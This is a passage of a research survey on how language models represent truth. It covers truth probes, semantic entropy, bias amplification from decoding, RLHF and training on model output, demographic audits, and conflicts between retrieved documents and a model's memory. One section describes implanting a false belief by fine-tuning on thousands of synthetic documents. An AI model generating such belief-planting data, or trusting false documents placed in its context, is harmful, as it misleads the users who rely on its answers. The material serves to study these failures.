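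Better data and more capable models seem to fix much of this. Marks and Tegmark's probes handled negation better when trained on both statements and their opposites. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that the direction for affirmative statements aligns more closely with the general truth direction in more capable models. The layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes on early layers mainly capture whether a sentence is affirmative or negative.

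Levinstein and Herrmann's other objection is harder to answer. Researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and for those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being "true and commonly believed" or easy to verify online. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would get the same score. Requiring logical consistency doesn't help, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals 1. Contrast-consistent search could therefore find that property instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark concede that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from common belief.

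*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some evidence against the objection. The direction that separates claims people believed in a past era from claims that were false even by that era's standards is almost at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that models represent being believed separately from being true, at least for historical beliefs, although the truth probes may track coherence or likelihood, as the paper notes. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found much more overlap between the directions for logical validity and plausibility, which had an alignment of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with at most 0.13 for other concepts.

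A model may not have a single truth direction. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), general and subject-specific directions coexist in the same model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) states that a two-way probe has no category for statements about things missing from the training data, so it classes them as true or false, sometimes with high confidence.

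### Falsehoods that the training text supports

A more direct test is to train a model on a well-supported falsehood and see how a truth probe classifies it. *Believe It or Not* fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, for example that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. A probe fitted to ordinary true and false statements then usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. The main exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as a changed law of gravity.

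Asserting the claim persuasively in the prompt affected the probe similarly, even though the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probe apparently detected whether the documents or the prompt supported a claim. In a smaller model, a stricter probe trained to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones.

This would be expected if training doesn't filter out consistent falsehoods, as Krestnikov found for most of the false rules he tested. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a truth signal would form at all. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, telling them apart helps a model predict what comes next. The paper's one-layer model first memorised facts and only later learned to separate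 true from false. On this account, a misconception that mostly appears in otherwise accurate text would be hard to distinguish from a truth.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar problem with errors that nobody had implanted. A model that answers that Barack Obama was born in Chicago is using a real association, because the two names often occur together, while a model that invents a birthplace for an unknown person has no such association. To tell the two kinds of error apart, the researchers blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

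In LLaMA-3-8B, existing detection methods reached an AUC of 0.86–0.93 on errors that didn't involve a strong association, but only 0.48–0.69 on errors that did. Errors involving a strong association made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, regardless of whether what it recalls is true.

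### Asking a model about its own answer

A model's output can also carry information about its errors. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a measure called P(True). The model proposes an answer, then evaluates whether that answer is correct, and P(True) is the probability it assigns to "True". For another measure, P(IK), a model is trained to predict whether it can answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, but P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

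P(True) does badly on misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), it scored 0.93–0.95 with Qwen2-7B on three ordinary datasets but 0.48 on TruthfulQA, about the same as guessing. Across several models, probes trained with labels scored 0.80–0.94 on TruthfulQA. These probe scores are not a strong reply to Levinstein and Herrmann, because Namjoo and colleagues showed that the wording of the benchmark's answers gives clues about which are true. They also showed that a classifier trained on internal representations did worse than chance when those clues were misleading.

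### Hidden knowledge

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the knowledge a probe can detect inside a model with the knowledge shown in its output. They pair right answers to a question with wrong ones, and define the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They say a model has hidden knowledge if scores computed from its internal states give a higher share than any score based on its output probabilities.

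One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
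| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The generation probabilities rank three pairs correctly, P(True) ranks five, and the probe ranks all eight. The model would have answered "BMW", the more familiar association, about three-quarters of the time, although its activations contained enough information to rank both Volvo answers first.

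Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher in relative terms (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50) than that of the best output-based method. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts. The probe's practical benefit is limited because it can only select from answers the model produces. Choosing the answer it scored highest among 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

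Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much hidden knowledge is already visible in the output probabilities. They asked a small Qwen3 model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it answered "YES" every time, although half did not. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. Comparing the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" gave an AUC of 0.89, because the gap in favor of "YES" was larger when the conclusion was valid. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

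That alone can't explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the ranking. But the gap could arise because their probe learned from labelled examples of the same four kinds of question, while the output-based scores had no such training. Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write their own answers, ten features of the visible text can predict correctness as well as a probe does. The 40% figure may therefore overstate how much knowledge is hidden.

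### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy needs no labels and no access to activations. Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used it to detect confabulations, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes as hallucinations that a model makes up. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, with two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the samples, the entropy is

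H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose a model gives ten answers about where a little-known chemist was born. Four name Leeds, three York, two Hull and one Bath. "She was born in Leeds" and "Leeds is her birthplace" count as the same answer, so differences in wording don't raise the entropy.

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 Leeds, 3 York, 2 Hull, 1 Bath | 1.28 |
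| 7 the misconception, 3 the expert finding | 0.61 |
| 10 the misconception | 0 |
| 10 the expert finding | 0 |

The spread of birthplaces correctly suggests that the model is guessing. But if all ten answers repeat the misconception that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the entropy is 0, and the misconception looks as certain as a correct answer repeated ten times. Even a model that gives the misconception a probability of 0.95 will repeat it in all ten answers about 60% of the time.

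*HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, treats low semantic entropy as a sign of factual grounding. This is reasonable for a question about a birthplace but not for one about a popular myth, since drawing more samples would not help if they all repeat the same mistake. In *The Confidence Manifold*, semantic entropy and two other output-based measures scored only 0.44–0.64 on TruthfulQA.

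Sampling also takes a lot of compute, so *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes linear probes that estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations instead. The probes learn to predict whether the model's answers would agree, so they should also miss a misconception that the model repeats consistently.

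## Measurements of amplified bias

If a model assigns 70% probability to a misconception and the chatbot always picks the most probable answer, every user will see the misconception. This is a simple case of amplification, in which a model's outputs are more lopsided than a stated baseline.

### Choosing a baseline

Most studies use one of two baselines, the training text or a population, such as a country's residents or the members of a profession. The choice can reverse the conclusion. For example, men might make up 60% of a profession but 80% of the people the training text shows in it. A model that makes 70% of its characters in that profession men would then exaggerate the skew relative to the population but reduce it relative to the text.

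The choice of baseline also affects where to look for the cause. If a model's outputs are only as skewed as its training text, the skew came from the people who wrote the text, and a different mix of text might correct it. If the outputs are more skewed than the text, something in the training or in the way the model picks answers must be adding to the skew. Most audits compare outputs only with a population, so they can't tell these two cases apart.

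In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) write that effects are typically stronger in model outputs than in either the training data or the people who produced it. Their commentary draws on earlier studies and does not give separate figures for the two comparisons. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) adds a third possible baseline, equal representation. By that standard, even a model that exactly matched a 70/30 population would be skewed.

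In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divide the model's collision probability by that of a baseline, which can be any distribution. The collision probability is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a 70/30 split, it is 0.70² + 0.30², or 0.58. The ratio is above 1 if the model's answers vary too little and below 1 if they vary too much.

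### How decoding sharpens a majority

Decoding is the step that turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option. Sampling draws an option at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for option i, and qᵢ is the chance that the program picks it. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the 70% answer's chance rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%.

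| Decoding | Misconception | Expert finding | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.90 |
| Temperature 1 | 70% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 1.27 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 1.72 |

The model's weights are the same in every row. Lowering the temperature reduces the probability of rare answers by the largest proportion. With two options, a temperature of 0.5 cuts a 1% answer to about 0.01%. Voting has a similar effect. If a program samples 11 answers at a temperature of 1 and reports the more common one, it reports the misconception 92% of the time.

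Sharpening favours whichever single answer is most probable, so it can also make the expert finding more likely. In the earlier case where the 70 mistaken passages gave seven different wrong answers, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the expert finding from 30% to 56%.

These figures treat each answer as a single token, but real programs apply the temperature at every token. Suppose the misconception passages open in three different ways, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, while every expert passage opens with "No", which has the remaining 0.30. Greedy decoding would then choose "No", although the misconception has a total probability of 0.70.

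### Raters who like familiar text

Post-training can build the same sharpening into the weights. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then trains the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ base model)

The second term penalizes moving away from the base model, which here means the model before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from the known result that, at the optimum of this objective, each answer's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β).

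Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency the paper calls typicality bias. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

To see what this does, suppose that familiarity adds α × ln(base probability) to an answer's reward. For answers that raters consider equally good in other respects, the optimum becomes

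new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β)

The exponent is above 1 whenever raters prefer familiar text, even slightly. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a 70/30 split becomes 84/16, the same as sampling the original model at a temperature of 0.5. If α is half of β, the split becomes 78/22, and if α is five times β, it becomes 99/1. A user who samples at a temperature of 1 still gets the sharpened probabilities. Sampling the 84/16 model at 0.5 sharpens them again, to 97/3.

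The formula applies to a misconception and an expert finding only if raters can't tell which is right. If they can, they will give the expert finding a higher reward, which may outweigh their preference for the familiar answer.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues show that the penalty can distort the result even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. With two answers and β = 1, the new share of an answer is

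base share × rater share / (the sum of this product over both answers)

where the rater share is the percentage of raters who prefer that answer. The formula in effect counts the base model's opinion as well as the raters'.

| Misconception's share in the base model | Raters who prefer the misconception | Misconception's share after training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 84% |
| 70% | 50% | 70% |
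| 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 70% | 10% | 21% |
| 99% | 30% | 98% |

Training reproduces the raters' preferences only if the base model gives the answers equal probability. In the last row, most raters prefer the expert finding, but its probability barely rises because the base model gave it so little. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this mismatch preference collapse, where the minority answer almost disappears. Dropping the penalty would not help, because a model that maximises reward alone gives all its probability to the answer most raters prefer, even if they split 51 to 49.

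Xiao and colleagues used OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, two fairly small models, in their experiments. Given two random answers to a prompt, the base models often put nearly all the probability on one of them, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Longer texts have lower probabilities, and the researchers suspect that differences in length caused many of the extreme splits, so the result is weaker evidence about minority opinions than it seems.

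They replaced the penalty with a term that rewards variety, which reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. The simplest version made OPT's text unreadable, so they applied the new term only to answers that the base model considered reasonably likely. But even a model that matched the reward model's preferences perfectly would repeat a misconception 70% of the time if 70% of raters believed it.

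Evidence is mixed on how much preference training reduces the variety of model output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study in which, after such training, the answers to a given question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions. Skobelev and colleagues cite another study in which the training reduced the variety of summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

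### Training on model output

Models increasingly learn from text that other models wrote, which can cause model collapse. The usual reference for this effect is Shumailov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024), who showed, according to Skobelev and colleagues, that repeatedly fitting models to model-generated data removes the rare parts of the original distribution.

The basic cause is sampling. If a model gives a claim 1% of the probability and writes 100 texts on the subject, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the claim. A new model that learned only from those texts and matched their frequencies would give the claim no probability, and neither it nor its successors could bring the claim back. (Real models leave some probability for things they have not seen, so the loss is less absolute.)

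Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 favours the majority claim. If each generation matched its predecessor's output, a misconception that starts in 70% of outputs would rise to 84%, 97% and then 99.9% over successive generations. At a temperature of 1, a minority claim's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for a similar effect on gender bias. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. They then had the model write new biographies and trained on those, for five rounds.

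The model wrote the biographies either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by composing a new one after seeing three real examples. Separately, the researchers varied whether each round continued training the previous model or started again from an earlier one. They also trained a control model repeatedly on the human-written biographies.

In the bias test, each model read human-written biographies it had not seen before and chose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The gender gap is the root mean square of the differences in accuracy between men's and women's biographies across 28 professions, which gives large differences more weight. The gap was 13.2 percentage points before any training on model output. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, on which the model started at 42.1%.

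| Training after the first round | Highest gap | Final gap | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 34.6% |
| Continued openings, same model throughout | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| New biographies, same model throughout | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Continued openings, fresh start each round | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| New biographies, fresh start each round | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

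In the control, which used human text, the MMLU score also fell a good deal, but the gap did not grow. The larger gaps therefore seem to come from the model-written biographies rather than from repeated training. One of these gaps later closed, but by then the model's MMLU score was near chance, so the model had probably become worse at the task rather than fairer.

With continued openings and the same model throughout, the change was clearest for nurses. The model initially recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and the difference grew to 43 points after five rounds. Results for other professions were erratic. For interior designers, the difference grew from 30 to 49 points by the fourth round and then fell to 21, so some caution is needed with individual figures.

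This experiment compares the model with itself before it trained on its own output, rather than with a text or a population. The researchers also discarded earlier data each round, which makes the set-up harsher than ordinary training. Proskurina and colleagues cite work showing that keeping enough human text can prevent or weaken model collapse.

### Stories about Indian rituals

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025), the best-known audit of caste and religion, compares GPT-4 Turbo's output with census data. The researchers had the model write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, so the results may not apply to current models.

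Half of the prompts asked the model to mention the main characters' caste where relevant, and the researchers used the other half to study religion. A third of the stories came from prompts that did not include earlier stories, and the rest came from prompts that did and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The researchers identified castes and religions by hand and compared their shares in the stories with those in India's 2011 census.

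Indian law groups disadvantaged communities into Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes, and everyone else belongs to the General castes. When the model had no access to earlier stories, it over-represented the General castes in every state. In birth stories, their share exceeded the census figure by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. In death stories, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh.

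Prompts that asked for another or a different story had uneven effects. In Rajasthan and Odisha, they sometimes overcorrected and left the General castes under-represented. In Uttar Pradesh, the General castes' share of birth stories was still 43 percentage points too high under one of these prompts.

The religious make-up of the stories was harder to change. Without memory, Hindus were significantly over-represented in all four states and for all three rituals. Muslims make up 14% of India's population but were nearly absent from the stories. Hindus remained over-represented in three states despite requests for variety. In Odisha, these requests increased the share of other religions, but Islam's share rose little, and many of the non-Hindu stories described a generic "tribal" ritual without naming a tribe.

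Seth and colleagues suggest that the model follows a "winner-take-all" pattern, in which even a small majority in the training text dominates the output. They did not measure the training text and note that they lacked good information about it. They reasonably argue that plenty of text by and about Indian Muslims exists online, but English-language writing about rituals in these states could still greatly overrepresent Hindus, and also overrepresent the General castes, relative to their shares of the population.

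Decoding is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers sampled at a temperature of 1. If the text was less skewed than the stories, the extra skew must already have been in the model's probabilities, perhaps because of preference tuning.

The stories, however, contained far more marriages between caste groups than real life does. Seth and colleagues think the model may choose the bride's and groom's castes independently. If three groups had shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, independent choices would produce mixed couples 54% of the time, whereas most Indian couples marry within their group. A model can therefore exaggerate the majority group's share of individuals and still produce too many mixed couples.

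### Audits of newer models

In a similar audit, *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) compared US labour statistics for 2023 with the profiles that GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium generated for American workers in 41 occupations. Each request was separate, so a model could not balance one profile against another.

Within an occupation, the models varied gender very little. For the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 did so for 99% of workers and Gemini for 89%. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the model reversed the real majority, usually by turning a mostly male job into a mostly female one. Women are 23% of American chefs, but they made up between 59% and 100% of the chefs each model invented. They are 20% of software developers, but they made up 85% of the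 developers Gemini invented.

The results for race show even more clearly that skewed output doesn't always favour the majority. Averaged over occupations, the models underrepresented White workers by 31 percentage points and Black workers by 9, and overrepresented Hispanic workers by 17 and Asian workers by 12. The overall racial diversity of Gemini's output nearly matched the labour statistics, although it made 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic.

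Van der Linden and colleagues attribute some of Gemini's results to efforts to increase diversity. This is plausible, but an outside audit can't confirm it. A model that learns to avoid one stereotype may end up with a different default.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied character names in stories by 20 models in four languages and found that these were also concentrated in ways that didn't match the population. On average, a model's most common name accounted for more than a fifth of its characters. In French, Leo made up 16.6% of characters but 0.7% of births. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common generated names were among the five most common in the civil registry.

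A small amount of post-training text may explain some of these habits. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work that traced one recurring pattern, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. In that case, the model would be reproducing a small, recent part of its training text rather than reflecting the whole corpus.

When the researchers banned each model's 20 favourite names, new names such as Hemlock became common instead. A version of the method from *Verbalized Sampling* worked much better. The models wrote stories with placeholders for names, then proposed several sets of names with a probability for each set, and a program picked a set at random, weighted by those probabilities. This reduced the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. The models could therefore produce many other names but rarely did so by default.

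The choice of baseline matters for newer models too. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) reports on 23,800 animal stories written by six models. The main character was masculine in 65.2% of GPT-5.1's stories and 62.7% of Gemini 2.5's, compared with 39.8% of similar stories that people completed. GPT-4o, at 40.2%, nearly matched the human writers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 34.3%, was below them. All four models were heavily skewed relative to a baseline of equal representation, since none made more than 4% of the animals feminine.

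### Models that vary too much

Some models vary more than their baseline. Skobelev and colleagues tested four small models (2 to 4 billion parameters) on three opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for one answer from a list. Three models' answers varied too little, with typical collision ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, while the ratio for Qwen3.5-2B was fairly close to 1.

They then had the same models write computer programs, and measured how similar the programs were in structure instead of looking for exact matches. Compared with human programmers, both Gemma models still varied too little, but both Qwen models varied too much. The typical ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 across the four models.

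Fine-tuning on human answers brought the ratios closer to 1. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Smaller amounts of data could move a ratio further from 1. Early in fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 before it fell back toward 1.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this improvement. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the difference between two distributions' collision probabilities is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. At a sampling temperature of 1, a model very close to the minimum cross-entropy on a body of text therefore can't be much more lopsided than that text. Large amplification relative to the training text must come from a poor fit, later training or decoding.

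A collision ratio of 1 doesn't mean that the answers are right. A model that gave the expert finding 70% of the time and the misconception 30% of the time would have the same collision probability, 0.58, as one that did the reverse.

A model can also appear to amplify a bias when researchers compare its output with the wrong part of the training text. In the earlier example, 70% of all passages contained the misconception, but 85% of forum posts did. A model that assigned the misconception a probability of 85% after a forum-like prompt would match its frequency in forum posts exactly, but a researcher who compared that figure with the whole corpus would report amplification. The same could happen with a request for a short English story about a "ritual", because the request resembles only some of the writing about Indian families.

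When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave five families of models the same story elements as pictures instead of words, names became more varied in four of them. This shows that how concentrated the names are depends on the prompt, but it doesn't show how often each name follows similar prompts in the training text.

### Skewed portrayals and false answers

If a model writes a hundred stories about Hindu weddings in Uttar Pradesh and none about Muslim weddings, the collection misrepresents the state, even though a fact-checker may find no error in any one story. An invented caste, by contrast, is an error within a single story. One of GPT-4 Turbo's stories was about a "Dashkumar" caste, which Seth and colleagues could not find in official lists or on the web. Such names were most common in stories set in Odisha, at 18.2%, compared with 2.4% for Uttar Pradesh.

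A model's fictional chefs should vary in gender, at least if the aim is to represent the profession. But when asked what share of American chefs are women, a good model should give the same checkable answer every time, which is 23% in the 2023 statistics. A model could answer that question correctly and still make every chef in its stories a woman.

Amplifying the majority helps on factual questions when the majority is right. If 97% of passages name the correct capital of a country and 3% name another city, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of the correct answer to 99.9%. With a common misconception, the same setting raises the error rate from 70% to 84%. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the model's probabilities can't show whether the majority is right.

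The majority answer is also the verified one when someone has checked the claim and most later writers have adopted the result. Agreement alone is weaker evidence, because writers copy from one another and a model may come to favour sources that agree with the rest of its text. If experts are split 70 to 30, giving only the majority view would hide the disagreement, so a verified answer would report both positions.

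## Experiments that set a document against the model's memory

Retrieval can add a checked document, such as a current guideline, to the prompt before a model answers. But the document may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. To study such conflicts, they give the model documents that they know to be right or wrong and see whether its answer matches the document.

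### How a document gets into the prompt

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, built a retrieval system along the usual lines. For the question "Is aspartame safe?", it works like this:

1. A language model turns the question into search queries. Wan and colleagues used one for each side, so that the search would find pages that disagree.
2. A search engine returns the top 20 pages for each query.
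3. A program strips each page down to plain text and cuts it into overlapping windows of 512 tokens.
4. A small separate model converts the question and each window into lists of numbers. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is higher when the window is about the same thing as the question, and the program keeps the best window from each page.
5. The program pastes the chosen windows into the prompt with the question, and the language model answers.

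None of these steps checks whether a page is true. In May 2024 a search engine told people to put glue in pizza sauce. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) traces this advice to a joke in a forum thread. Developers can add some checking by searching only a collection that experts have reviewed. Wan and colleagues searched the open web and withheld each page's address and date from the model, so it could tell a regulator from a blogger only from clues in the text.

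A correct document in the prompt can greatly improve a model's accuracy. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records and other facts. GPT-4o answered 47% correctly from memory and 94% with the right document in the prompt. Its accuracy rose from 9% to 97% on recent news, but only from 58% to 86% on drug doses.

### Two results that seem to disagree

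Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made false documents by swapping names. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. One passage said that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

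*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarises the result as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time. It contrasts this with *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), in which models shown a fluent passage that contradicted their own answer followed the passage about 96% of the time.

The 47% needs careful interpretation because Longpre and colleagues report a wide range. Their models returned to the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions, and up to 75% after training on another. They also use a measure called the memorisation ratio, which leaves out answers that match neither source. If a model gives its original answer on 20% of questions, the document's answer on 50% and a different answer on 30%, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

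Jeripity Venkata attributes the disagreement to the quality of the documents. If someone changes only the name, the rest of the passage still fits Germany, and a model can detect the mismatch. A passage written from scratch to support the false answer has no such mismatch. Jeripity Venkata did not test this directly, but *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* compared both kinds of passage on the same models. The models tended to keep their own answers when shown passages with swapped names and to abandon them when shown fluent ones. Some of Longpre and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. When they replaced a number or date with a name, which makes no sense in the passage, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

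Training may matter as well. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a model from before the chatbot era, on questions paired with retrieved passages. The worse the passages were in training, the more often the model ignored passages afterwards. It also kept its own answer most often on questions it had seen in training. Adding passages with swapped names to the training set cut the memorisation ratio on training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) likewise found that models trained with several passages per question rarely fell back on memory if the passages reliably contained the answer (less than 3.6% of the time on one dataset and 8.5% on another).

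So the older models seem to have learned how much to rely on documents from how useful documents had been in training. Today's chatbots were trained very differently, which might explain some of the gap.

### The same false sentence in different conversations

Jeripity Venkata's own experiment used 450 questions from PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues wrote to compare popular and obscure subjects. In one version, a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, came before each question. In another, the model first answered without any document. Its answer stayed in the conversation, and the next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, the model was told that the document might contain errors and that it should use its own knowledge.

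| Model | Right with no document | Followed the false sentence alone | Followed it after giving an answer | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

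The 99.1% came from a prompt that contained only a sentence and a question, with no instruction on how to use the sentence. Someone who writes such a prompt may want an answer based on the sentence, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. The last column shows that Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always disregarded the sentence when asked to. When told to use only the document, all five models did so every time.

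For GPT-5.5, answering first made a difference only if the answer was really part of the conversation. Merely telling it "You said" followed by its earlier answer, in the same message as the false sentence, left it following the sentence 98.2% of the time. The same reminder was enough to affect the two open models, lowering the rate to 80.2% for DeepSeek and 70.0% for Llama. (The longer conversation also contained the warning that a new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not deserve all the credit. DeepSeek's drop is partly due to replies that gave neither answer, which made up a quarter of the total.)

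Well-known facts were harder to override. After giving its own answer, Claude followed the false sentence on 95.3% of questions about the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 71.7% of those about the third with the most. The figures were 84.6% and 53.8% for Llama, and 94.6% and 71.0% for GPT-5.5, although the paper's discussion mistakenly gives GPT-5.5's 94.6% as the figure for well-known facts. Gemini's rate hardly differed between the two groups.

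A model that resisted the document could still be wrong, since the models initially answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly. Llama kept its correct answers more often than its wrong ones. When shown its earlier answer, it followed the false sentence on 57% of the questions it had got right and 83% of those it had got wrong. The other four models showed no significant difference. Llama's resistance was also partly due to absurd sentences, including one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul.

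### Plausible passages and instructions

Instructions worked much less well in *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025). The researchers first identified the answer a model consistently gave to a question, then showed it passages for and against that answer. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 chose its original answer 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with it, but only 33.7% of the time if a plausible passage supported a different answer. With an implausible passage, such as one attributing the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to a dance party, it still chose its original answer 71.8% of the time.

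When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 was also about 31 points less accurate with implausible passages than with ones that matched its own answer. Implausible passages hardly affected its performance on tasks that required only copying a sentence from the passage.

It isn't clear why these results differ so much from Jeripity Venkata's. Sun and colleagues used whole passages instead of single sentences, and their questions came from collections where more than one answer is defensible, so a model that changed its answer was not necessarily making a mistake. Jeripity Venkata's prompt also warned that the document might be wrong. Instructing a model to trust its memory over the document is at best a partial defence against bad documents.

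### When only one of the two is right

If a test used only false documents, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring them all. Wu and colleagues avoided this in ClashEval by giving each model the correct document as well as versions with the answer changed, from slightly wrong to ridiculous. They then looked at the cases in which only the document or only the model's own answer was right.

| Model | Took a wrong document over its own right answer | Took a right document over its own wrong answer |
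|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
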